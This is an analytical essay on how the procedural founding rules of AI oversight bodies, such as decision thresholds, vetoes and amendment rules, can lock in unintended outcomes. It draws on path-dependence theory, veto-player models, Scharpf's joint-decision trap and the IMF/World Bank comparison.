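# How the founding rules of AI oversight bodies can lock in unintended outcomes

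## Founding rules, stable outcomes and the AI bodies now being set up

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute had no legal power to insist on access. It regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

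The episode stemmed from the British government's choice in 2023 to set up the institute without a right to demand models. Anyone who creates an oversight body makes similar choices at the start about who belongs to it, how it votes, who can block it and how its rules can change. These procedural choices are its founding rules, and they matter most and are hardest to change when members disagree.

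Proposals for AI bodies have mostly been about what the body should do. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 of them into seven models by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Its introduction lists as open questions whether a body should decide by consensus or simple majority, and how its mission should be updated. Governments are now answering both questions in practice, at an early stage. The review cites an objection by a scholar named Roberts that governments formalised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) only after almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments. AI has had no comparable period of assessment, so the founders of AI bodies are writing procedures for a technology they know less well than the IPCC's founders knew climate change, and they are presumably more likely to be surprised by the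 results.

### Five kinds of founding rule

The examples below draw partly on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has examined its founding agreement article by article.

- Membership covers who belongs and who admits newcomers. WAICO is open to every state, but its Council approves each application.
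- The decision rule is the share of members that must agree before the body acts. WAICO's Council first seeks consensus, which usually means that a proposal passes without a vote if no member formally objects, and falls back on two thirds of the members present and voting.
- A veto is one party's power to stop a decision alone. Under voluntary testing, each AI company has a veto over whether the British institute sees its models.
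- Agenda power is control over which proposals come up for decision, and when. A chair who can leave a draft off the timetable can kill it without anybody voting against it.
- The amendment rule is the procedure for changing the other rules. If it requires every member's consent, one satisfied member can keep all the others as they are.

In political science, a veto player is any person, state or group whose agreement is needed for a change. A veto can exist without being written into a body's rules. If a body decides by consensus, every member has a veto, and a company can have one simply because it owns what the body wants to inspect. In September 2026 the US government came close to being a veto player for British testing, although it had no seat in the institute.

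Founding texts also leave gaps. Magliveras finds no detail in WAICO's agreement about the authority of the Council's chair, and expects the Council to supply it in its own rules of procedure. If so, the Council's first members will allocate much of the power over its agenda after the agreement is signed.

### Equilibrium and lock-in

An equilibrium is a situation that lasts because nobody able to change it gains by doing so. Nobody has to maintain it, and it may be unfair or disliked by most of the people living under it. People often use the word more loosely to imply balance or fairness. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, for instance, Tony Oweke writes of a "fragile equilibrium" between political legitimacy and scientific credibility, meaning a balance that somebody has to maintain.

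If a body has n members and k of them must agree to a change, then n − k + 1 members can block it. In a body of 30 where everybody votes, blocking a change takes 15 members under simple majority (k = 16), 11 under a two-thirds rule (k = 20) and one under consensus (k = 30). Suppose 24 of the 30 want to replace the status quo, which is whatever stays in force if the body decides nothing. They succeed under simple majority or a two-thirds rule, but under consensus any one of the other six can stop them. The status quo can then last for years, because the 24 who would gain from the change need the agreement of an objector who gains nothing from it.

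An arrangement is locked in when leaving it has become much harder than choosing a different one would have been at the start. At the founding conference, the same 24 states could have refused to sign until they got a two-thirds rule. Once they have accepted consensus for both amendments and ordinary business, they can only win the objector over or leave. The appeal of leaving depends on their outside option, meaning what they could do, and how well they would fare, if they quit or bypassed the body. If the objector hosts the leading AI companies, a rival body without that state would have few models to test.

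Many old rules survive because members are content with them. These rules are not locked in, because the members could quickly drop them if they changed their minds.

The term "unintended equilibrium" is narrower still, covering only equilibria that most members would leave if they could and that the founders neither sought nor foresaw. The second condition excludes many cases, such as deadlock that the founders expected and accepted to get a reluctant state to sign.

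### Four tests

To count as an unintended equilibrium that a founding rule produced, an outcome has to pass all four of these tests:

1. Is the outcome stable?
2. Do most members want something else?
3. Did the founders neither seek it nor foresee it?
4. Did the rule cause it?

A rule may last simply because nobody has tried to change it, so age alone is weak evidence of stability. Surviving a serious attempt at reform is stronger evidence. The interruption of British testing was not a stable outcome, since it was over in 17 days. The institute's dependence on company goodwill is a better candidate for one, because it dates from the founding and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ending it would take legislation.

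On what members want, their conduct counts for more than their speeches, because a government can deplore a deadlock that suits it. Votes, formal proposals and withdrawals are the better evidence. The count is by member, so a majority of small states is a majority even where a few large ones pay most of the budget. (A national institute has no members. The nearest equivalent is the parties to its arrangements, meaning its own government and the companies that give it access.)

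Intention is probably the easiest of the four to get wrong. The evidence is in drafts, negotiating statements and explanations of votes, but anyone reading them afterwards knows the outcome, which makes it look more obvious than it was. Founders also disagree with each other, so one state may have wanted a result that the others overlooked. An outcome that the founders did intend may be a case of entrenchment, which means deliberately making a rule hard to change.

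Showing that a rule caused an outcome requires a guess about what would have happened under a different rule, and the British case shows how uncertain that guess can be. If Parliament had given the institute a legal right to see models in 2023, the American companies would have faced a British demand and a conflicting American request in September 2026, and it isn't clear that testing would have resumed any sooner. The interruption ended when the US government changed its position, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The best evidence on causation comes from comparing bodies that differ only in the rule, or one body before and after it changed the rule, but such comparisons are hard to find in international politics.

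### The AI bodies as of December 2026

- AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain's dates from November 2023 and relies on voluntary access; Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, France and Japan among them.
- The European AI standards committee, formally Joint Technical Committee 21 of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, dates from 2021. Delegates from national standards bodies draft technical standards there, which companies can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.
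- The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 independent experts come from all regions and publish assessments of the evidence, including a first thematic brief that they announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that goes back to the same resolution, held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras judges that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation.
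- WAICO began with 29 signatories on 16 July 2026, among them China, Russia and Brazil, as The Next Web reported in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November China's foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members and described China as the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. WAICO's functions include aligning members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, in civilian matters only.
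- Multi-stakeholder bodies seat companies, civil society groups or experts beside governments. The newest arrangement of this kind comes from Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories include Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but neither the United States nor China. They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and the text contains no voting rule and no amendment procedure.

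In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. If that body is set up, its founders will still be free to choose all five kinds of rule.

The UN panel, the Global Dialogue, WAICO and the Paris arrangement are all less than eighteen months old. It is too early to tell whether their rules have become hard to change, so most of the evidence on durability has to come from older constitutions, international organisations and standards committees.

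### Four views of how long founding rules last

Four views compete over what happens to founding rules, or over what ought to happen to them.

Early rules become hard to change because members invest in them and build habits around them, until leaving is far harder than it once was. This is a form of path dependence, in which early events change which later outcomes are possible or how hard they are to reach.

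A rival view is that founding rules reflect who held power when they were written, and are likely to change when power shifts.

On another account, the rules stay in place while their effects change. This can happen through drift, when circumstances change but the rule does not; layering, when members add new rules alongside the old ones; or conversion, when members put old rules to new uses.

The fourth view is that founders should make some rules hard to change, so that a temporary majority cannot remove protections that members relied on when they joined.

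The hardening view and the power view differ on whether leaving keeps getting harder even when the strongest members want out, and on whether a written rule can restrain a member that would do well on its own. Drift, layering and conversion raise the separate question of whether an unchanged text is any evidence of an unchanged result. If it often isn't, people who see old rules as traps and people who see them as safeguards may both be wrong to focus on the text.

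The case for entrenchment depends on when difficulty of change is a fault and when it is the purpose. Facts about how rules behave are relevant to that question but don't settle it. Two people could agree that a consensus rule will last for fifty years and still disagree about whether that is a good reason to adopt it.

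## The view that early rules harden

The argument that early choices harden came into political science from economics, where Brian Arthur and Paul David developed it in the 1980s to explain how one technology can drive out its rivals without being better. It rests on increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive or more likely. Economists had mostly assumed that a change prompts responses that counteract it. When oil becomes expensive, for example, people burn less of it and drill for more, so the price comes back down and the shock has little lasting effect. Under increasing returns, an early shock can keep affecting events long afterwards.

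### The urn

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) explains the idea with an urn holding two balls, say one red and one blue. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two reds and a blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3, and the chance of a third after that is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, so such a run is not unusual. The urn then holds four reds and one blue. The expected long-run share of red is now 80%, because the expected final share always equals the current share. The chance that blue ends up with more than half the balls is only 1 in 16.

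The same run of luck has a much smaller effect if it comes late. When the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing three reds in a row raises the expected share of red from 50% to about 51.5%.

Pierson takes four properties of such processes from Arthur. Nobody can predict the outcome at the start, the outcome gets harder to change over time, early accidents don't cancel out, and the result may be worse than an alternative that people passed over. The urn illustrates all but the last, since nobody is better off with red than with blue.

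Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, replaced the random draws with people who choose. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 in value with every ten adopters, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, and so on. After 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all adopted it instead. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later exposition, Arthur also proved that when adopters with opposite tastes arrive in random order, after some point all newcomers pick the same technology, whatever their own preference.

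The best-known real case is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) describes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. On David's account, typists learned QWERTY because the machines had it, and manufacturers kept building it because typists knew it, even though August Dvorak had designed a faster layout in the 1930s. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) applied the idea to organisations. People who share a history form matching expectations about each other, which let them coordinate without anybody in charge. The channels and codes an organisation uses to pass on information also resemble durable equipment, because they are hard to replace once people depend on them.

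### What does the work of the extra ball in politics

The view that early rules harden depends on some mechanism that makes a rule more likely to stay in place the longer it has been in force. There are four main candidates.

Sunk costs are the most familiar reason early rules harden. Founders spend money and political effort on a new body, its staff build systems around its procedures, and a replacement would need all of that again. Pierson dislikes the term, because economists use it for money that is gone and should have no bearing on the next decision. The investment in an existing body does bear on whether to replace it, because it still yields something and a better arrangement would yield nothing until somebody had invested in it.

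Learning also makes early rules harder to change. Delegates who have spent ten years working under a rule know how to get a text through it, and a different rule would make some of that skill useless. Coordination has a similar effect, because a procedure is more useful to each member when the others use it too. Members who expect the procedure to last also plan on that basis, which helps it to last.

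The last possible reason a rule hardens is that the members who benefit from it defend it. Pierson treats this as separate from anything in Arthur's work on technology. An actor with authority can use it to rewrite other rules in its favour, and a small early advantage can grow until the losers no longer think it worthwhile to fight. Open conflict then disappears, and outsiders may mistake its absence for consent.

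These forces probably don't affect every founding rule equally. Set-up costs and learning apply mostly to the body as a whole, including its staff and working methods, but replacing consensus with a two-thirds vote takes one sentence in a treaty and no new staff. If a decision rule hardens, this is more likely because other arrangements have come to depend on it and because somebody gains from it.

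Pierson argues that hardening should be more common in politics than in markets, and harder to undo. A badly run firm loses customers to a rival, but few public bodies have a rival ready to take over their work. Failure is also harder to trace to its cause, because politics has no equivalent of price and the effects of a rule may take years to appear. Politicians tend to look no further than the next election, and reform usually causes its sponsors trouble at once but benefits their successors. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on the long-term finances of the US pension system, saying that in 2010 they would be "some other guy's problem". Finally, the designers of public bodies often deliberately make their rules hard to change.

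Pierson cites as evidence Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. That is impressive in a society that changed so much, but the other 30 had fallen below the mark, and an association can survive while replacing most of its rules. The figures show that organisations last, which is a weaker claim than that their founding rules do.

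Pierson also concedes that governments can sometimes move from one path to another by ordering everyone to switch at once, as the British government did with the metric system. He regards this as an easy case because the burden of switching was fairly low and the main difficulty was getting people to do it at the same time. Even that would be harder for an international body, which usually has no authority above its members to give the order.

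### Five members and one number

A rule can also outlast its support because of the way votes add up, even if nobody has invested anything. Suppose five governments create a body to decide how strictly to test AI models, on a scale from 0 to 100. They want levels of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and they set policy at 20. Of any two levels, each government prefers the one closer to its own. The choice of decision rule looks unimportant at this point, because no government's preferred level is more than 10 points from the policy and a majority prefers 20 to any alternative.

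Some years later, the models are more capable, and the governments have drawn different conclusions from this. They now want 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

Under unanimity, policy stays at 20. The member at 10, who already finds 20 too strict, would block any rise, and the four members who want more would block any cut.

A four-fifths rule lets those four act without the member at 10. The least ambitious of them, at 30, now sets the limit. The present policy of 20 is 10 below that member's preference, so the member will accept any increase to a level below 40, which is 10 above it. A proposal of 25 would also pass, but the same four members would then vote to raise the level to 30. Policy ends up between 30 and 40, depending on who writes the proposal. The member at 30 would propose 30, and any of the other three would propose just under 40.

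Under majority rule, with everyone free to make proposals, policy moves to 50 because the members at 50, 70 and 90 have the votes to move it there. After that, the members at 10, 30 and 50 can defeat any higher proposal, and those at 50, 70 and 90 can defeat any lower one.

| Decision rule | Votes needed | Policies that would survive any challenge | Where a policy of 20 ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
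| Unanimity | 5 | 10 to 90 | 20 |
| Four-fifths | 4 | 30 to 70 | between 30 and 40 |
| Majority | 3 | 50 | 50 |

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of veto players on this kind of reasoning, and set it out most fully in his book *Veto Players* (2002). He and other theorists call the policies in the table's third column the core. These are the policies that the members able to make a change could never agree to leave. A wide core makes the status quo stable, and the core's width depends on how far apart the veto players are. Under unanimity, the core ran from 10 to 30 at the founding and now runs from 10 to 90, although the number of members and the text of the rule have not changed.

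In this theory, a body gets stuck because its members' preferences are far apart, not because it has many members, as is commonly assumed. If ten more governments joined, all wanting levels between 10 and 90, no policy would become harder to change. If the member at 10 left, the remaining four could raise the level to between 30 and 40 even under unanimity.

It also shows when lock-in fails. Suppose the member at 10 moves up to 40 and the others stay where they are, so that all five want more than 20. The levels are then 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90, and policy rises to between 30 and 40 with everyone's consent. Unanimity preserves an old policy only while members disagree about which way to move. A serious accident, or another event that pushed every government in the same direction, could therefore lead to reform even under the strictest rule.

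### Why the rule protects itself

The four members who want stricter testing might try to replace unanimity with a rule that is easier to meet. If changing the rule also takes unanimity, the member at 10 will refuse for the same reason as before, because the choice of rule affects the testing policy. Under the present rule, the policy would be 10 away from what that member wants. It would be 20 to 30 away under a four-fifths rule and 40 away under majority rule.

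The other four aren't united either. The member at 30 would gain, or at worst lose nothing, from a four-fifths rule. But majority rule would move policy to 50, which is further from 30 than the old policy was, so that member would side with the member at 10 against it.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives an exact test of whether a voting rule can survive a vote on itself. A rule that requires s votes for a change is self-stable if fewer than s members prefer any given alternative threshold to s.

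All three rules in the example pass this test if the members consider only thresholds of a majority or more and policy starts at 20. Unanimity survives because the member at 10 prefers it to the alternatives. Under a four-fifths rule, three members would rather have majority rule, but they need four votes. Under majority rule, the members at 10 and 30 would like a higher threshold, but they need three votes. So whichever rule the founders wrote down will stay in force, even though the choice seemed to matter little when they made it. Policy will be 20 under unanimity, between 30 and 40 under four-fifths, and 50 under majority rule.

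Barbera and Jackson show that in yes-or-no decisions generally, changing the voting rule can't change the outcome once members know what they want. If a proposal's supporters have enough votes to change the rule, they already have enough to pass the proposal. Fights over rules can only change the outcome earlier, while members are still unsure which side they will be on.

At that earlier stage, the results support the hardening view less. Barbera and Jackson give each member a probability of favouring change when an issue comes up. In one of their examples, four of ten members have a 1% chance of favouring it and six have a 99% chance. The four cautious members would most like a threshold of eight votes, and the six eager members a threshold of four. Simple majority, at six votes, isn't self-stable, because the eager members have the six votes they need to lower it. A threshold of four isn't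 self-stable either, because the four cautious members can then raise it. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. In another example, with five members, no threshold is self-stable, and the body would keep changing its rule.

Barbera and Jackson suggest that this instability helps explain why so many constitutions have a separate, stricter rule for amendments. California did the reverse with school bonds. Until 2000, they needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement by simple majority. Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55%, passed with 53.4%.

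Using majority rule for ordinary business and requiring unanimity to change the voting rule is a self-stable combination whatever the members are like. Majority rule gives members the highest total chance of getting what they want, so any move away from it makes at least one member worse off, and that member can veto the move. If the five governments adopted this combination, their voting rule would be permanent but testing policy could still rise to 50, so a founding rule that nobody can change doesn't necessarily hold policy in place.

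### Stability that comes from the agenda

The five-member example has a single scale, so majority rule settles on the middle member's position. With two issues, majority rule usually has no stable outcome. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that real legislatures, which deal with many issues at once, are still fairly stable because their procedures restrict which proposals members can vote on. He called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable only because of a body's agenda rules.

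Suppose three members decide both how strict testing should be and how much of the results to publish. The first wants 20 on both scales, the second wants 80 for strictness and 20 for publication, and the third wants 50 for strictness and 80 for publication. If policy stands at 50 for strictness and 20 for publication, and the agenda rules allow votes on only one issue at a time, nothing can change. One member wants less strictness, one wants more and one is content, while two members are content with publication at 20.

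If the rules allowed packages, the first and last members could propose strictness of 45 and publication of 25. That is closer overall to what each of them wants than the original policy, so it would pass by two votes to one. Another package could then defeat it, and another could defeat that one, and so on indefinitely. Voting on the two issues separately keeps the original policy in place, though the founders may have separated them only to keep two working groups from interfering with each other.

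Shepsle's argument explains why an outcome lasts as long as the procedure does, but not why the procedure lasts. William Riker, another political scientist, objected that members who keep losing will eventually try to change the procedure. Barbera and Jackson's test is one way to check whether they would have the votes. Agenda rules may be easier to change than voting thresholds, since many bodies let an ordinary majority rewrite their rules of procedure.

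### The joint-decision trap

Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, applied this kind of reasoning to West German federalism and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. He wanted to explain what he called "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". Governments complained about the Community for decades but neither reformed it thoroughly nor left.

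Scharpf traces the trap to two conditions. The central body needs the member governments' agreement to make decisions, and that agreement has to be unanimous or nearly so. He adds that small groups of governments tend to decide unanimously even where the formal rules don't require it, because each would rather lose some useful decisions than risk being outvoted on a vital one.

Economists often defend unanimity by arguing that nobody consents to a deal that leaves them worse off. Scharpf agrees, but only for single decisions. If states fail to agree on a new treaty, each carries on alone, so the treaty has to offer every signatory something better than that. Once the treaty is in force and hard to leave, the existing policy continues whenever they fail to agree, however badly it now fits the circumstances.

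His main example is the Community's farm policy. France wanted to sell food in the other member countries, and West Germany wanted to protect its farmers' high prices. The founders opened the market, kept prices close to German levels, and had the Community buy whatever farmers couldn't sell. Farmers responded by producing more, and the cost rose from just over 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. According to Scharpf, even the Germans, who had insisted on the high prices, had greatly underestimated how much the scheme would grow. By the time they understood this, changing the scheme required everyone's agreement.

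That is good evidence that the founders didn't foresee the outcome, but weaker evidence that most members wanted something else. Britain and West Germany were the large net contributors to the budget, and Scharpf accepts that countries receiving more than they paid had less reason to object. The governments also managed to change the policy in 1984, when they agreed to milk quotas and some other adjustments after Britain had threatened to leave and the money had nearly run out.

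The trap also blocks attempts to reform the decision rule. In the 1970s the West German federal government needed the states' help against unemployment and inflation. The states never refused outright. A refusal might have made their veto a public issue. Instead, they compromised on policy in exchange for money and control, and the federal share of tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. The federal government always had a more urgent problem than the constitution, so it put off the confrontation that might have improved its position. An AI body that had to respond to a new model every few months could easily put off reforming its own rules in the same way.

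Later events only partly fit this account. In the Single European Act of 1986, governments that each held a veto agreed to let large majorities decide a long list of routine matters, though Scharpf doubted that this would make much difference in practice. In *No exit from the joint decision trap?*, Scharpf could point to a German commission set up in 2003 that failed to agree on constitutional reform, although he blamed the failure on its choice of procedure and subject matter. But in 2006 both houses of the German parliament passed a reform that, among other things, ended the joint planning of university building. Governments can therefore leave a joint-decision system by consent, although doing so is evidently slow and difficult.

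### The objection that bad lock-in is rare

The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of this argument. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they complain that its supporters conflate three different claims. The first, that early choices are often costly to reverse, is trivially true, and many of those choices were good. The second is that choices often turn out badly when nobody could have known better at the time, which Liebowitz and Margolis deny is inefficiency in any useful sense. The third, more striking claim is that people stay with an inferior option although they know, or could have known, of a better one that was worth the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis call this remediable and think it is rare in markets.

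*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) disputes the famous examples of lock-in. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the US Navy study that people often cite as evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is superior, and other studies found little or no advantage over QWERTY. Beta, the home video format often said to have been better than VHS and to have lost by bad luck, had a picture about as good as that of VHS and a two-year head start. Buyers left it because VHS tapes could hold a whole film, so if anything, the case shows people leaving an established path quickly.

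They also answer Arthur's example with the payoffs of 20 and 34. Somebody can make money from a better technology that people pass over. Whoever owns technology B can sell it cheaply to the first adopters and recover the loss later, when B is worth 34 to each user. Buyers who expect a hundred others to follow can also see that B will be the better choice.

Pierson replies that this argument depends on conditions that politics mostly lacks. Nobody can patent a voting rule or raise capital against the benefits of a better one. He also rejects the idea that only remediable mistakes matter. A government deciding what to do next may have little use for knowing that a past mistake was unavoidable, but a scholar explaining why an institution looks the way it does still has to go back to the early choice. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, similarly argues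 that their classification is of limited use for studying history and misleading about policy.

The two sides disagree less about institutions than their tone suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis say that bad arrangements "might have considerable permanence" where people cannot make voluntary, enforceable deals. They are less confident about law than about markets, because new law builds on old law. But they also cite a study of American states' statutes on limited liability companies, which found that the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

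Their challenge is still a useful test of any claim that a founding rule has locked an oversight body in. If most members would gain from a change, why don't they pay the objector to accept it? In the five-member example, suppose each member loses one unit for every point of distance from their preferred level. If the level moves from 20 to 50, the member at 10 loses thirty units and the member at 30 loses ten. The other three gain thirty each, or ninety in all, so they could compensate both losers in full and still have fifty units to share.

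Governments sometimes compensate a member that would lose from a rule change. Scharpf describes side payments and package deals as the normal way of settling disputes when many parties hold vetoes, but he also identifies conditions under which they fail. The objector may be defending something without a price, such as sovereignty or control over its own officials. Its losses may be too uncertain for anyone to say what would cover them. There may also be no overall gain to share, if members are bargaining over who bears a common loss. Pierson's work on collective action suggests that compensation may also fail because each member that gains would prefer the others to pay.

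AI testing could easily meet the first two of these conditions. A government that hosts a leading developer may see inspection as a national security issue, and nobody can say with much confidence what a stricter rule would cost that developer in five years. But when the objector's losses are mostly commercial and fairly predictable, a deal should be possible. If a rule stays in place for years in such a case and nobody offers a deal, it may have more support than its critics think.

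## The view that rules follow power and give way when power shifts

Instead of paying the objector, the governments that wanted stricter testing in the five-member example could leave. Suppose the members at 50, 70 and 90 could found a separate body with a testing level of 50. Each still loses one unit for every point between the policy and its preferred level, so moving from the present level of 20 to 50 would gain each of them 30 units. If each lost 40 units by founding the new body, through spending on staff, delay and lost access to the other members' AI companies, they would stay and the old level would last. If each lost 25, they would leave unless the other two members agreed to a level of at least 25, at which point they would gain no more from the stricter policy than they lost by founding the body. If each lost only 10, the level would have to rise to 40 to keep them.

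The unanimity rule is the same in all three cases, so every member still has a veto. But the veto protects an objector only up to the amount the other members would lose by bypassing it.

People who think that rules follow power see any founding rule as the record of a bargain among parties who needed each other when they signed it. Once some of them no longer need the others, they demand new terms, and if refused, they leave, start an alternative or stop obeying. On this view, an old rule has usually lasted because it still suits whoever could overturn it.

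### Riker's argument from unstable tastes

William Riker reached a similar conclusion from the instability of majority voting on several issues at once. Shepsle had attributed the stability of real legislatures to their agenda rules. Riker (1980) answered in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* that people choose those rules too, and he called institutions "congealed tastes".

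Suppose three states have to decide whether the body's own laboratory, the companies themselves or outside contractors will test AI models. State A ranks the options in that order. State B prefers the companies, then contractors, then the laboratory. State C prefers contractors, then the laboratory, then the companies. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, because A and C prefer the laboratory to the companies, A and B prefer the companies to contractors, and B and C prefer contractors to the laboratory.

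Now suppose there are three possible agenda procedures, and everyone knows that each would lead to a different one of these results. The states will rank the procedures as they rank the results, so every procedure also loses to another. Riker, in a passage reproduced in *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011), concludes that rules are "just more alternatives in the policy space" and that people who keep losing under them will try to change them, often successfully. He allows that instability in rules probably takes longer to appear than instability in policy.

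The argument works only if a majority can choose the procedure. If a switch requires unanimity, a state that would lose from it could block it, possibly forever.

Under a fixed voting rule, the option the founders start with can determine whether a group is stable. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe four voters who need three votes to make a change. Four of their five options form a cycle in which each beats the next, while the fifth neither beats nor loses to any of them. The group will stay at the fifth option if it starts there, but it will never reach that option from any of the others.

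Fiorina and Shepsle still agree with Riker that losers have many ways to upset an outcome. Besides changing the rules, they can leave, introduce new options, get people to think about the existing ones differently, or take the decision to another body. Most models of voting exclude all of these by assuming a fixed set of members and options.

### Breaking a rule without amending it

Members can also ignore the amendment rule. Shepsle's 1979 theory took procedures as given, but Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, accepts that a self-governing group can't commit itself to its own rules, because nobody outside the group enforces them.

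Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) give two examples from parliaments in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*. In 1881, Irish members obstructed business in the British House of Commons by talking endlessly. The Speaker, Henry Brand, cut off the debate and called a vote, although the rules gave him no power to do so. In 1890, the minority in the US House of Representatives refused to answer the roll call, which left too few members counted as present for a valid vote. Speaker Thomas Reed had the clerk count them anyway. Majorities supported both men, and both chambers soon rewrote their rules to permit what the Speakers had done.

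Shepsle also imagined a US Senate majority leader who gets around the two-thirds vote required to end debate on a rule change. The leader declares that the Senate is a new body after each election, and a simple majority upholds the claim. In November 2013 the Senate did something similar when it decided, by 52 votes to 48, that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations, although the written rule still required three fifths.

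These cases are good evidence that a determined majority can override a procedure that protects a minority, but weaker evidence about international bodies. The Irish members had no other parliament to go to, and the House of Commons could carry on without their cooperation. If the other members of an international body break its rules to outvote a government, that government can leave, and the body then loses oversight of its AI companies.

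### Rules that fit the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) offer a less combative account in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, arguing that states choose rules deliberately to solve particular problems of cooperation. They try to explain five features of an institution: its membership, the range of issues it covers, how much it does centrally, how members control its decisions, and how flexible its arrangements are. They base their explanation on four features of the problem: how much states disagree over who gets what, how many states are involved, how tempting it is to cheat, and how uncertain everyone is.

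They use this to predict that states that contribute much more than others will have more control. They also predict that when states are very uncertain about the future, each will want more control over decisions, to protect itself against a bad surprise, and all will want more flexible arrangements.

The last two predictions can conflict for AI bodies, whose founders face a great deal of uncertainty. Each government may want both a veto, in case the technology develops in a way that hurts it, and rules that can adapt. But if the veto covers amendments, any one government can stop the rules from adapting.

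Rational design suggests that many old rules may survive simply because they still work. Members may complain about consensus for decades and still keep it because the states they most need would never have joined without it. But people can find a use for almost any surviving rule if they look for one. The theory is also better at explaining why members chose a rule than why the rule survived after the original problem changed. A fairer test is whether rules change when circumstances do.

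### The IMF and the World Bank

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy compares the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in his article *Explaining Institutional Change*. Both came out of the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, and both give more votes to members with a larger financial stake. The article treats their membership and internal rules as identical. If founding rules alone determined how the two bodies developed, they should have changed at about the same pace.

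A dissatisfied member can find an alternative to the World Bank more easily than to the International Monetary Fund. Lipscy points out in *Renegotiating the World Order* that many kinds of donor can finance development, so a government that dislikes the Bank can lend by itself or through another bank. Handling financial crises favours a single institution because it requires worldwide monitoring, large sums at short notice and somebody to take the blame for unpopular conditions. Lipscy therefore expected voting power to follow economic weight more closely at the Bank than at the Fund.

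In the early 1980s, Japan had the world's second-largest economy and wanted a matching share of the votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It threatened to withhold money from both if it didn't get them. It became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984. At the IMF, it had to wait for a review that members agreed in 1990, which tied it with Germany for second place.

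To measure the gap, Lipscy divides a country's share of IMF votes by its share of world output. A score of 1 means the shares match, while a country with 10% of output and 5% of the votes would score 0.5. He compares the wartime Allies in the G7 (the United States, Britain, France and Canada) with the former Axis countries (Germany, Italy and Japan), whose votes lagged behind their economies for more than half a century. By contrast, he finds that votes at development lenders such as the World Bank often closely mirror economic power and contributions.

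Output is a rough measure, because the IMF's formulas also count trade and currency reserves. Lipscy replies that the large members negotiate the formulas, and that actual voting shares don't always follow them. He finds a similar lag in appointments, though language and labour markets also affect these. In 2012 France had 337 high-ranking officers in international organisations, Germany 260, Canada 161 and Japan 49.

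In an interview for APARC's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy concludes that bodies facing competition adjust or collapse, while those without it can resist change and still matter. Each of the two rival views therefore applies in some cases, because early rules become hard to change when members have no alternative body to turn to and follow power when they do.

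The IMF still fits this view. Changing its formula for voting shares takes 85% of the votes (Boston University, 2025), and the United States holds 16.6% (World Inequality Database, 2026), so all the other members together have only 83.4%. The ministers who advise the Fund acknowledged in 2024 that realigning the shares was urgent, but no new formula can pass unless the United States accepts it.

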